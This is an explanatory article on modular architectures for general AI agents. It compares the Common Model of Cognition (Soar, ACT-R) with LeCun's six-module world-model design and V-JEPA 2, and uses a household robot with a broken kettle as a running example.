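# Modular architectures for advanced AI: what parts a general agent might have, and how the way it is built decides them

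## What counts as a module in an intelligent agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. A general agent would have to do this across many kinds of task. It would need to recognise what is in front of it, remember what happened earlier, predict what an action would lead to, judge whether that outcome would be good, choose what to do, and notice when something has gone wrong. A modular architecture gives these jobs to separate parts, called modules, and specifies what information passes between them. The interface between two modules is the channel that connects them and the format of the information it carries.

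Philosophers and psychologists have argued about modules of the human mind since the early 1980s, and in the same decade roboticists were building machines out of semi-independent behaviours. The computer scientist Bryson points out in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience* that they did not all mean the same thing by "module". A workable general definition is a part of a system that does a distinct job and exchanges only limited information with the other parts.

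An agent's architecture, in this sense, specifies which modules exist, how they connect, and each module's inputs and outputs, but not the algorithm inside it. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) compares this to a car assembly line. The line determines that the axle goes on before the wheel, and the wheel before its bolts. It doesn't determine whether a worker tightens the bolts one by one or a robot tightens them all at once. Two agents can likewise have the same architecture but otherwise be very different.

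### Three meanings of the word

To an engineer, a module is a unit of construction that appears in the plans, such as a file of code, a circuit board, or a layer in a neural network.

People who study what a mind or machine does often use "module" to mean a functional role instead, a job done for the whole agent, such as predicting or evaluating, regardless of what the part doing it is made of or where it sits. Barrett and Kurzban's *Modularity in cognition* defends this usage for the human mind. They argue that evolutionary psychologists spoke of modules mainly because of functional specialisation, and that much of the criticism these psychologists received overlooked this.

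In neuropsychology, a module is a part whose removal impairs some abilities but spares others. For example, some people with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but otherwise see normally. The strongest evidence of this kind is a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one ability and spares another, and damage in a second place does the reverse. Researchers run the same test on artificial systems by ablation, disabling or replacing a part to see which abilities suffer.

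The three can pick out very different things, as Jonas and Kording (2017) showed in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*. They took a simulation of the processor from an early Atari games console, a chip with 3,510 transistors that engineers understand completely, and studied it as a neuroscientist would study a brain. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped only one game when removed.

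The test of selective loss wrongly classifies some of the chip's transistors as specific to Donkey Kong. Each of those transistors belongs to some general circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and one game happened to depend on it in a way the others did not. The part is a transistor, its role is to help with an operation such as addition, and the loss is the ability to run Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording suggest that the choice of tasks causes much of the problem, and that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been running a program that only repeated one arithmetic operation. The size of the part also matters. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about the same difficulty, an investigator compares computers that have been hit with hammers and finds that those with no picture all have damaged video cards. In that case the part,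 its role and the loss match, although the investigator still doesn't know how a video card works.

Conversely, an ability can be separable when no physical unit is. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied small networks that had learned eleven laboratory tasks, including responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. In one type of network, most neurons took part in both of these tasks. Disabling the neurons that looked most specialised gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, because damage to one task also impaired the other. The researchers then searched for patterns of activity spread across many neurons and removed those instead. The score rose to 0.37, or to 0.47 when they allowed a more flexible kind of pattern. The two tasks therefore relied on partly separate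 machinery that disabling individual neurons had not revealed. Because the search was set up to find patterns that would each suffice for one task, the stronger evidence for this separation comes from the ablation on fresh data.

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) observe in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that dividing a network into blocks does not guarantee that the blocks take on meaningful functions. They cite earlier work in which a training penalty pushed a network's connections into clusters, but the clusters did not reliably become more specialised than parts of an ordinary network.

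### Fodor's criteria, and why belief is a problem

The most influential account of mental modules is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). It lists nine typical features of modules, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) discusses in detail. Four of them matter most for artificial agents.

- Domain specificity: the module answers a narrow range of questions, about faces, say, or about the grammar of a sentence.
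- Encapsulation: while it works, the module can use only its inputs and whatever it stores itself, and not the rest of what the system knows.
- Mandatory operation: the right input sets it going whether or not that is wanted. A native speaker of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
- Speed: for Fodor, roughly half a second or less.

Fodor cared most about encapsulation, which helps explain the other properties, since a process that draws on little information can finish quickly and can't take the agent's wishes into account. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them, because the visual system doesn't use the viewer's knowledge that they are equal.

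Fodor thought that perception and language worked like this but that the central process of deciding what to believe did not. He argued first that any fact may turn out to bear on any question. He took science as his model, where botany could in principle constrain astronomy if someone saw the connection. He added that we judge a hypothesis partly by how well it fits with everything else we believe, for instance by its simplicity and plausibility, and that these are properties of the whole body of belief. A process that works this way needs access to everything the system knows, which an encapsulated process by definition lacks. If modules must be encapsulated, then no module can form beliefs or make plans, since planning relies on beliefs.

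Denying that belief formation is so wide-ranging is not a very promising reply to the argument, which needs it to be only fairly wide-ranging. The better reply is that modularity comes in degrees. Fodor himself asked only that a module have most of the features "to some interesting extent". The philosopher Peter Carruthers went further and weakened encapsulation itself, allowing a module to draw on some outside information while it works, but not all of it. Under that definition a planner can be a module. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the point but argues that it somewhat changes the subject, because it shows central systems to be modular in a sense that Fodor never denied. That seems right for the debate about minds, but the weaker sense is the useful one for someone designing an agent, because a designer can decide how much information each part can consult.

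A part can also have access to far more information than it looks up. For example, a program might read only three lines of an enormous database. The philosopher Richard Samuels used this point against the claim that thinking must be encapsulated to finish in reasonable time. But it also sharpens Fodor's difficulty, because something has to choose which three lines to read.

Researchers are still working out how a narrow module can use general knowledge. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that our understanding of other people's minds resembles a small programming language with special words such as "knows" and "wants". The language contains nothing about mazes or the rules of games. When a person thinks about somebody lost in a maze, the facts about walls come from outside the language, as part of the program written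 for that occasion. The module can therefore use general knowledge while staying narrow. The proposal rests on worked examples, and it leaves open how to choose which outside facts to bring in, roughly as Fodor did. Another suggestion is that modules post their results in a shared space, where each picks up what it can use. A global workspace is a shared space with limited capacity.

### Near-decomposability

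If modularity is a matter of degree, it would help to say what varies. The economist and AI pioneer Simon gave an answer in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), two decades before Fodor. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible compared with the interactions inside them.

Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are nearly equal, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. He described the heat flow in a table with a row and a column for each cubicle, where each entry is the rate of flow between two cubicles. When the cubicles are listed room by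 room, the large entries form square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small value ε.

Each part therefore behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods is affected only by some aggregate of what they are doing. For example, once the temperature in a room has settled, one thermometer reading is enough to describe all its cubicles. A good interface in an agent does more or less the same thing. A part that plans a route needs the information that the door is shut, but not the millions of pixel values from which a vision system worked that out.

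Simon also used a story about two watchmakers to argue for why complex things tend to be built this way. Both make watches of a thousand pieces and have to put down their work whenever the telephone rings. One builds each watch in a single run, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down. The other makes stable sub-assemblies of about ten pieces and then combines them. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for every piece added, the first man needs about four thousand times as long per watch. The figure illustrates the advantage of stable intermediate stages, though Simon did not take it seriously as an estimate for biological evolution. Software engineers rely on the same advantage when they test one component at a time.

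Near-decomposability describes how strongly parts are connected, not whether each cluster does a recognisable job. Some researchers measure the two separately. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) uses one number, Q, for how far a network's activity falls into clusters, and other indices for how differently two groups of neurons relate to the network's inputs and outputs. Simon had to make an exception for consumption in an economy, because it has strong links to nearly all industries, while most industries deal mainly with a few others. An agent in which every part reads from and writes to one shared memory has a similar structure.

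### Gradient training and end-to-end training

A programmer who writes an agent's parts by hand decides where the boundaries between them are. Most current AI systems rely on neural networks, which nobody writes by hand, so it matters how these networks acquire their abilities.

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training repeats the same steps for one example after another. The network produces an output, and a formula turns the difference between that output and the desired one into a single number, the error. A calculation that runs backwards from the output then finds, for every weight, the slope of the error, which is how much a tiny increase in that weight would raise or lower it. Together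 these slopes are called the gradient. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This works only if every step between a weight and the error is smooth enough to have a slope. A rule such as "if the door is locked, turn back" has no slope, so an ordinary gradient cannot pass through it.

End-to-end training applies this procedure to a whole system at once, so one error on the final output adjusts all the parts together. A robot's vision network and action network might both learn only from whether the robot completed its task. The alternative is to train the vision network first, on labelled pictures, and connect it afterwards. Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, grants that with end-to-end training every adjustment serves the final goal, and nobody has to invent a substitute goal for each part. He objects that the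 training does not enforce the designer's plan. An engineer may label one block "memory" and another "planning", but the labels do not affect the calculation, and nothing makes a block learn its intended job or only that job.

Glasmachers supported this with a simple experiment. He chained together small modules, each of which only had to pass on one of ten symbols through a narrow middle layer. One module learned this easily, but each additional module multiplied the training time by about ten. With five modules, eight out of ten runs had failed after a billion gradient computations. Engineers now routinely train far larger and deeper networks, so the result is weaker evidence than it once was about what end-to-end training can handle. The observation about labels does not depend on this experiment. Designers can help keep parts distinct by giving a part its own error signal or training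 it separately, and controlled experiments have examined which pressures have this effect.

### Comparing designs

These distinctions let us ask the same four questions about designs as different as a set of symbolic rules and a trained network.

- What is the principle of division? Bryson, following Fodor, separates horizontal modules, such as memory or judgement, which serve everything the agent does, from vertical ones, each of which handles a single skill from start to finish. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots from vertical modules alone. Fodor's own picture of the mind has vertical modules for perception and a horizontal reasoner behind them.
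- What passes between the parts? It may be symbols, sentences, lists of numbers or a single score, and the answer largely determines what one part can know about another.
- Who or what sets the boundaries? A designer can fix them in advance, software can enforce them while the system runs, or they can appear in training without anyone having asked for them.
- How much exists? A diagram, a simulation and a working machine are very different kinds of evidence.

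A single task makes the answers easier to compare. Suppose someone asks a household robot to make tea. The robot fills the kettle, puts it on its base and presses the switch. No light comes on, and two minutes later the water is still cold, because the kettle is broken. There is a saucepan in the cupboard and a working hob. This example is hypothetical, so any account of how a design would cope with it is an interpretation of the design.

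Handling even this small mishap takes most of the jobs listed at the start. The robot must have expected warm water to be surprised by cold. It has to recall the saucepan, predict what would happen if it put the pan on the hob, weigh that against asking for help, and remember throughout that the person wanted tea. It also runs into Fodor's problem, because the fault might be in the kettle, the socket or the supply to the whole street, and checking whether the refrigerator is humming would help it tell which, even though the refrigerator has nothing to do with tea.

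## The Common Model of Cognition: memories joined by a decision cycle

Researchers have been building agents out of separate memories since at least the early 1980s. They call such a system a cognitive architecture: a fixed set of memories and processes that serves any task. A programmer then adds the knowledge a particular task needs. Two of the oldest and most widely used are Soar, which John Laird and others developed mainly to build AI agents, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson and others developed mainly to model human behaviour. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what these two share with a third architecture, Sigma. They first called this a standard model of the mind, and later the Common Model of Cognition. It specifies which parts a human-like mind has and how they connect, but not how to implement them.

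### Five parts and one cycle

Perception turns signals from the senses into symbols. Working memory holds the current situation, the agent's goals and intermediate results. Procedural memory holds skills, usually as rules with a condition that tests working memory and an action that changes it. Declarative memory holds facts and experiences. Motor control turns commands into movements.

Nearly all communication goes through working memory, where each of the other parts has its own area, called a buffer. A rule can access declarative memory only by placing a cue in that memory's buffer. The cue is a partial description, such as "a container that can go on a hob", and declarative memory returns the one record that matches it best. The only link that bypasses working memory runs between perception and motor control.

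One decision cycle goes as follows.

1. Perception updates working memory. In the tea example, it might add that the kettle is on its base and the light is off.
2. Procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects a single action.
3. The action changes working memory. It may record a conclusion, put a cue in the buffer for declarative memory, or issue a motor command.
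4. The other parts carry out these requests at their own pace and put the results in their buffers, where the next cycle can use them.

In models of human behaviour, a cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, so anything that takes a person longer has to be a sequence of cycles.

Learning adds rules and facts and adjusts the numbers attached to them. Laird (2021) explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that the parts and their connections stay the same whatever the agent learns, and that there are no extra modules for planning, language or metacognition (reasoning about one's own reasoning). All five parts are horizontal modules, as defined in the previous section, because each serves every task.

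### Two ways to fill in the scheme

In ACT-R, working memory consists only of a fixed set of buffers, each holding one small record. Rules can't test anything else, so an agent in the middle of a long calculation has to store intermediate results in declarative memory and retrieve them later. Each record has a numerical activation, which is higher when the agent has used the record often or recently, or when related items are in the buffers. ACT-R can't retrieve a record whose activation is too low. Each rule has a numerical utility, which the system adjusts after rewards, and on every cycle ACT-R fires the one rule with the best combination of match and utility. These limits make ACT-R awkward for engineers to use, but they help psychologists model how people lose track of things.

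Soar puts no limit on the size of working memory. It chooses between operators, which are larger units than rules (Laird, 2022, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*). An operator can be an outward action, such as moving a block, or an inward one, such as searching memory. Separate rules propose, evaluate and apply operators, and all the rules that match fire in parallel. The evaluation rules produce preferences, for example that one operator is better than another, that the agent should reject an operator, or that an operator has a certain expected reward. A fixed procedure then uses these preferences to select one operator.

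Sometimes Soar can't select an operator, because none has been proposed or because it has no basis for choosing between several. At other times it selects an operator that no rule can carry out. Soar treats each of these cases as an impasse and creates a substate (called a subgoal in older descriptions), a separate area of working memory for resolving the impasse. The same decision cycle runs inside the substate, with the same rules and long-term memories, and can reach further impasses.

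Once the substate produces a result, a learning process called chunking traces the result back to the facts in the original situation that it depended on. It stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action, so that next time there is no impasse. ACT-R's counterpart merges two rules that fired one after the other. The merged rule starts with a low utility, and ACT-R has to learn it several times before using it. Soar can use a new rule immediately, which makes it a less faithful model of people, and researchers who wanted it to match human learning closely had to add a similar delay.

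### The broken kettle in Soar

Suppose the household robot runs on Soar and a programmer has given it sensible rules for kitchens. It selects an operator for making tea, but no rule can carry out that operator directly. The resulting impasse creates a substate, where rules propose smaller operators such as filling the kettle, pressing the switch and waiting for the water to boil.

While the robot waits, the same operator stays selected for many cycles. Soar registers this as an impasse too, but the robot can't tell from the impasse that the kettle is broken. Laird notes that an action that takes time produces the same signal as missing knowledge, and that the usual response is to keep waiting. The robot therefore needs a rule that concludes the kettle isn't heating if the water is still cold after two minutes. Once this rule fires, the rule that proposed waiting no longer matches, and Soar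 withdraws the proposal.

If no rule proposes anything else, a new impasse arises, and the robot can search its memories in the resulting substate. Soar divides declarative memory into semantic memory, for facts, and episodic memory, for snapshots of past situations. A cue for something that heats water could retrieve the hob from semantic memory, and a cue for a saucepan could retrieve the episode in which the robot last saw one in the cupboard. Rules can now propose two operators, one for heating the water in the pan and one for asking for help.

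If nothing favours either operator, they tie, and Soar opens another substate. There the robot copies the situation, applies each operator to the copy and compares the outcomes. Using the pan would produce hot water without disturbing anyone, so the robot creates a preference for it. This breaks the tie, so Soar deletes the substate and the robot goes to the cupboard. Chunking adds a rule to prefer the pan when the kettle isn't heating and the hob works. If somebody had repaired the kettle in the meantime, the change in perception would have removed the proposals and ended the deliberation, because the cycle keeps checking every level.

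In this episode the robot planned, predicted and evaluated, although the architecture has no separate planner, world model or critic. Rules in procedural memory did the predicting and evaluating, so the quality of the plan depended on whether those rules described hobs and pans correctly.

Checking whether the refrigerator is humming is harder to explain. The robot would think of it only if its memory linked the kettle to the electricity supply and the supply to the refrigerator. Activation helps because it spreads from items in working memory to related records, by one step in ACT-R and by several in Soar. The agent can then choose which three lines of the database to read with little computation. But this depends on existing links, so it doesn't solve Fodor's problem of how an agent notices a connection for the first time.

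### Whether metacognition needs a new part

Some architectures, such as MIDCA and Clarion, add modules on top of ordinary reasoning to monitor and correct it. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) argues that these modules are unnecessary. On this account, thinking about one's own thinking uses the same cycle and memories as other thinking, and differs only in its subject. The agent needs information about itself in working memory, and the paper proposes three extensions to supply it.

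The first is a process-state buffer for each part, which records how that part's work is going. It might record that a retrieval failed, the degree of confidence in a result, or a sense that the answer is in memory even though it hasn't been retrieved. The second is episodic memory, so that the agent can review how it reached a decision. The third is a way to represent past or imagined situations so that the agent can reason about them as if they were real without mistaking them for the present.

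In one example, a one-armed robot has to put leftovers in a refrigerator. It opens the door, puts one item in, closes the door, and immediately opens it again for the next. Its instructor tells it to do better. The robot replays the episode from memory, finds that it keeps returning to exactly the same situation, and learns not to close the door while there are items left.

The proposal adds a memory store to the original Common Model, which had only one declarative memory, but it adds no new reasoner. The size of the change depends on the architecture. Soar already has separate episodic memory, and its substates represent both impasses and imagined situations. Sigma has substates but a single declarative memory. ACT-R has neither substates nor a separate episodic memory, and its programmers mark hypothetical situations by convention.

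The unified design also limits what an agent can find out about itself, because the agent can't read its own rules, only what they put into working memory. Laird and colleagues accept this limit in exchange for efficient processing and consistency with neural models of memory. A faulty rule can also cause errors in both the original decision and the monitoring of it, because both use the same procedural memory. The proposal is supported by worked examples, but not by an experiment comparing it with a separate monitor.

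### Tests against brain scans

Since the Common Model describes human-like minds, researchers can compare it with human brains. Andrea Stocco, a co-author of the metacognition proposal, and his colleagues published the main test in 2021. They matched each part of the model to a brain region and used scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large brain-imaging dataset of healthy young adults. The tasks included working memory, language, mathematics, decision-making and recognizing emotions. *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI*, which applies the model to Parkinson's disease, says this line of work used recordings from 200 people.

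The method, dynamic causal modelling, measures how well a proposed set of connections reproduces the activity in the scans. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) gives its basic equation as dy/dt = Ay + Cx, where y is the activity of the regions, x is the input from outside, such as the appearance of a picture, and C contains how strongly the input drives each region. A is a table of the influences between regions, and an architecture specifies which of its entries can be nonzero. The method estimates the strengths, simulates the scans, and scores the fit with a penalty for complexity.

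Researchers compared the Common Model with six other ways of connecting the same five regions. Three had a single hub through which all activity passed, and three were hierarchies running from perception to action. The Common Model fitted best. Sibert and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 168 people lying in the scanner without a task, and the Common Model again fitted best. For input, they simulated slow background waves and let every wave drive every region, so the waves had a good chance of explaining the activity without any connections between regions.

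These results are about wiring and don't show whether, for instance, the basal ganglia contain anything like rules. The method also ranks only the candidates researchers supply, and one candidate was very similar to the winner. Sibert and colleagues point out that the Common Model is roughly a hub design with working memory in the middle, plus a direct link between perception and action. In *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data*, Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021) partly avoided the reliance on supplied candidates by deriving a network from the 2021 study's data. They tested whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's, and the resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model.

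Steffen and Sibert's *Less Than the Sum of its Parts* raises a more serious doubt. They studied 100 people doing a social task and confirmed that the Common Model beat the six rivals. Then they checked, for each person and each region, whether the model predicted the region's activity better than a flat line at its average.

| Part of the model | Brain region | People (of 100) for whom the model beat a flat line |
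|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensory cortex | 94 |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | 54 |
| Motor control | Motor cortex | 45 |
| Procedural memory | Basal ganglia | 9 |
| Declarative memory | Medial temporal lobe | 5 |

Predictions beat a flat line in all five regions for only two people. The winning model didn't stand out on this measure either: it beat the flat line for an average of 41.4 people per region, and its rivals' averages ranged from 39.4 to 42.4. Steffen and Sibert don't conclude that the two long-term memories should be removed from the model, because the basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan, and a region can be essential to a task while being equally active in all its conditions. But their result considerably weakens the evidence from the earlier comparisons. If a model captures nothing of what happens in the two memories, its overall score is poor evidence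 about how they connect to the rest.

### The objection from EPIC

David Kieras, who co-developed an architecture called EPIC for modelling fast, skilled human performance, objects to two of the Common Model's constraints. EPIC agrees with the model on most points, including the 50-millisecond cycle. In *EPIC Lessons for the Proposed Standard Model of the Mind*, Kieras first disputes the limit of one deliberate action per cycle. EPIC fires every rule that matches, so it can start two responses at once. Kieras argues that people can too, and cites experiments in which people given suitable training and instructions did two tasks together without interference. On his account, apparent bottlenecks in thought often come from having only one pair of eyes or hands, or from instructions that encourage people to do the tasks one at a time.

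He also shows that the constraint is less definite than it sounds. Anyone could convert EPIC's rules into a system that fires one rule at a time by adding a special rule for every combination that might fire together. The system would behave identically, but it would need more rules, and they would be more complicated. He says the remaining constraint is a limit on how often the agent's state can change, and he would include only that limit in the model.

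He also criticizes the assumption that attention restricts how much perception passes to working memory. EPIC passes on everything the senses can resolve and uses rules to select from it. Kieras and his colleagues used this arrangement to account for almost all the variation in detailed data on people listening to two voices at once.

Soar is a partial answer to the first point, because its rules already fire in parallel and only the choice of operator is serial. Laird acknowledged in 2021 that there was no consensus on whether the unit of action is one rule or several. In the 2025 description of the Common Model, procedural memory still selects a single action on each cycle. Kieras's case is strong for quick, practised tasks, but EPIC has no learning mechanism and its models generally leave out problem-solving and long-term memory. The case is therefore little evidence on whether a serial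 choice is a good idea when an agent has to deliberate, as the robot did over its saucepan.

### What hand-written symbols make easy and hard

A developer can pause a Soar agent and read its goals, the operators under consideration and the preferences that decided between them. The developer can also write rules that forbid an action outright. Laird gives the example of a robot that learns from reward how to approach an object, while hand-written rules prevent collisions from the start. The learned values influence a choice only when the other preferences leave it open.

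The interfaces are also stable. Each part accepts a fixed set of commands and reports its status in a fixed place, so an engineer could replace a robot's vision system without rewriting the robot's rules, if the new system supplied the same symbols. This stability holds only within an architecture. ACT-R and Soar are similar enough to share a common description, yet Laird reports that nobody can automatically convert programs written for one to run on the other.

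Broad knowledge is much harder to acquire. Chunking can only summarise reasoning the agent could already do. Reinforcement learning improves the choice between operators, but a new kind of task may need new rules to define what counts as a reward. Episodic memory records everything but does not generalise from it. Soar cannot learn general facts automatically, although an agent can store them deliberately and a programmer can load existing databases such as WordNet, a dictionary arranged by meaning. ACT-R does store records automatically, but only those that have already passed through its buffers.

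In the tea example, someone has to make sure the robot knows that saucepans hold water, hobs get hot, a dead light suggests a fault and people dislike being interrupted, and then do the same for every other room in the house. Language models learn much of this from text, and designers have since built software around them that reuses the Common Model's types of memory.

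## LeCun's six modules: planning with a learned world model

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed that an agent would acquire this everyday knowledge largely by watching, as infants seem to, and by learning to predict what happens next, so nobody would have to write down that hobs get hot. LeCun, then at Meta, calls it a position paper and says that almost all of its ideas appeared in earlier work. Control engineers, for example, have planned with predictive models since the 1950s. He combines these ideas into an agent with six modules, many of them trainable neural networks. The modules exchange lists of numbers, whereas Soar's parts exchange symbols.

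### The six modules

Perception turns camera images and other signals into a representation, a list of numbers that estimates the current state of the world. The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts the next state, whether the world changes on its own or the agent takes a particular action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that researchers use the term "world model" loosely. LeCun means a simulator of the aspects of the world that matter for the task.

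The cost module reduces a state to a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's discomfort. It has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost measures present discomfort. Designers hard-wire it, and learning cannot change it. In a robot, overloaded joints, extreme heat, a low battery, or the sight of a person in pain could raise it. The critic is a trained network that predicts future intrinsic cost.

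The actor proposes sequences of actions and sends the first action to the motors. Short-term memory stores states with their costs. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand. It might tune perception to look for saucepans, or set a sub-goal by changing what the cost module measures.

The critic learns from short-term memory, where the agent stores the time, the state and the intrinsic cost after each action. In training, the critic receives an old state, s[τ], and predicts the intrinsic cost at a later time, τ + δ. The training program adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error, (IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))², where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the output of the critic, which LeCun also calls the trainable cost. Suppose a person becomes annoyed after waiting ten minutes for tea, and annoyance raises the intrinsic cost. After enough such episodes, the critic gives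 a high cost to the waiting itself.

LeCun's design has separate modules for prediction and evaluation, which Soar handles with its rules. All six modules are still horizontal.

### The planning loop

The agent has two ways of acting. In the reactive mode, a network called a policy maps the current state directly to an action. In the planning mode, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Perception encodes the observation x as a state, s[0] = Enc(x).
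2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1].
3. The world model predicts the result of each action in turn, s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]), and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor calculates how a small change in each action would change F, and shifts the actions in the direction that lowers it. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until F stops falling.
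6. The agent carries out the first action, observes the result, and starts again.

The cost of a state, C(s), is the intrinsic cost plus the critic's estimate. Both are weighted sums of terms, such as one for heat and one for a low battery, and the configurator sets the weights.

A small example with invented numbers shows how step 5 works. Suppose the household robot has given up on the kettle and put the saucepan on the hob. Its state consists of two numbers: d, how far the water is from being hot enough for tea, and h, the heat of the hob. At first d is 10. In each two-minute step the robot chooses a hob setting a, which makes h equal to a and lowers d by a. The intrinsic cost is h², because very hot objects are dangerous. The critic's estimate is d², because a person who is kept waiting gets annoyed. Over two steps the total is

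F = (10 − a[0])² + a[0]² + (10 − a[0] − a[1])² + a[1]².

The actor first proposes a setting of 3 for both steps. The world model predicts that d will fall to 7 and then to 4, so F = 49 + 9 + 16 + 9 = 83. The slope of F is −16 for the first action and −2 for the second, so turning up the hob would help in both steps, but much more in the first, because early heat shortens the wait in both. The actor raises each setting by a tenth of the size of its slope, to 4.6 and 3.2, and F drops to 65.4. Further rounds bring the settings to 6 and 2, where both slopes are zero and F is 60. The robot turns the hob to 6, checks the water after two minutes, and plans again. If the hob is broken too, the water will be colder than predicted.

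Planning takes a lot of computation, because every round runs the world model through all the steps. LeCun therefore suggests using finished plans as training examples for the policy, so that the agent can later act well without planning. Chunking serves a similar purpose in Soar. LeCun also gives the agent only one world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. What the agent learns in one task can then help in another, but it can plan only one complex task at a time. This limit affects only planning, unlike the Common Model's limit of one action per cycle. Several trained policies could run at once, which fits the practised double tasks that Kieras described.

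### Why the modules have to be differentiable

Step 5 needs the slope of F with respect to every action. As in training, the calculation runs backwards, here from the cost through the world model to the actions, so every module along the way must be differentiable, meaning that it has a slope. A robot can't run this calculation through the physical world. Without a world model, it can find out how a hob setting affects its discomfort only by trying different settings, which LeCun describes as slow and potentially dangerous. With a differentiable world model, it can work out the effect in advance.

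The same calculation can extend to the weights of the actor, world model and perception modules, so the whole system can be trained end to end. But training the modules jointly can blur their separate roles, as Glasmachers warned.

Gradient planning adjusts actions in small steps, which some decisions don't allow. The robot can turn a hob from 3 to 4.6, but it can't move gradually from using the saucepan to asking for help. LeCun acknowledges this and would use other methods for these choices, such as searching a tree of possible decisions. He also warns that gradient planning may be very difficult in practice even with differentiable modules.

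### Predicting representations instead of pixels

The obvious way to train a world model is to show it video and have it predict the next frames. But nobody can predict every ripple on a pond or every leaf moving in the wind, and LeCun argues that a model shouldn't spend its capacity on trying. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present observation x into a representation s_x, and another turns the later observation y into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x. The error is the distance between two representations:

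E = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)).

The encoders can leave out details that are irrelevant or unpredictable. The extra input z represents whatever the present doesn't determine. In LeCun's example of a car approaching a fork in the road, z represents whether the car goes left or right. For the robot waiting by the kettle, s_y might include the temperature of the water but not the pattern of the bubbles, and z might represent whether the kettle works.

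This training can easily fail through collapse, in which the encoders produce the same numbers for every image. The prediction error is then zero, but the representation contains no information about the world. One remedy is to train the system to give mismatched pairs of observations a high error. LeCun argues against this because the number of pairs required may grow exponentially with the size of the representation.

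LeCun prefers to make the representations informative directly. VICReg, a method he helped develop, adds two penalties to the error. One applies when a number in the representation barely varies from one example to the next, and the other applies when two numbers vary together and so duplicate each other. The extra input z must also carry limited information, because otherwise it could contain the whole answer and the predictor would only have to copy it.

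A JEPA's plan is harder to inspect than a Soar agent's, because its predicted states are unlabeled lists of numbers. A separately trained decoder can turn these states back into rough pictures, but it can show only what the encoder kept.

### V-JEPA 2: from internet video to a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested these ideas on real robots. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict the representations of the hidden parts from the visible ones. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a second encoder, which receives no gradient and whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's.

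The videos contain no record of motor commands, so the model couldn't learn from them what a robot's actions do. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Each action in these recordings is a change in the position, angle and grip of the robot's hand. The recordings included failed attempts, with no labels to show which attempts had succeeded.

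The researchers specified the arm's task with a picture of the goal. The cost was the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal picture. The actor used the cross-entropy method, which doesn't need gradients. It drew random candidate actions, kept those with the lowest cost, drew new candidates close to them, and repeated this several times.

The team tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot behaviour. The table gives averages over both laboratories.

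| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a target position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With so few trials, only the large differences mean much. For example, V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at placing the cup than at grasping it in a separate task, even though placing requires grasping.

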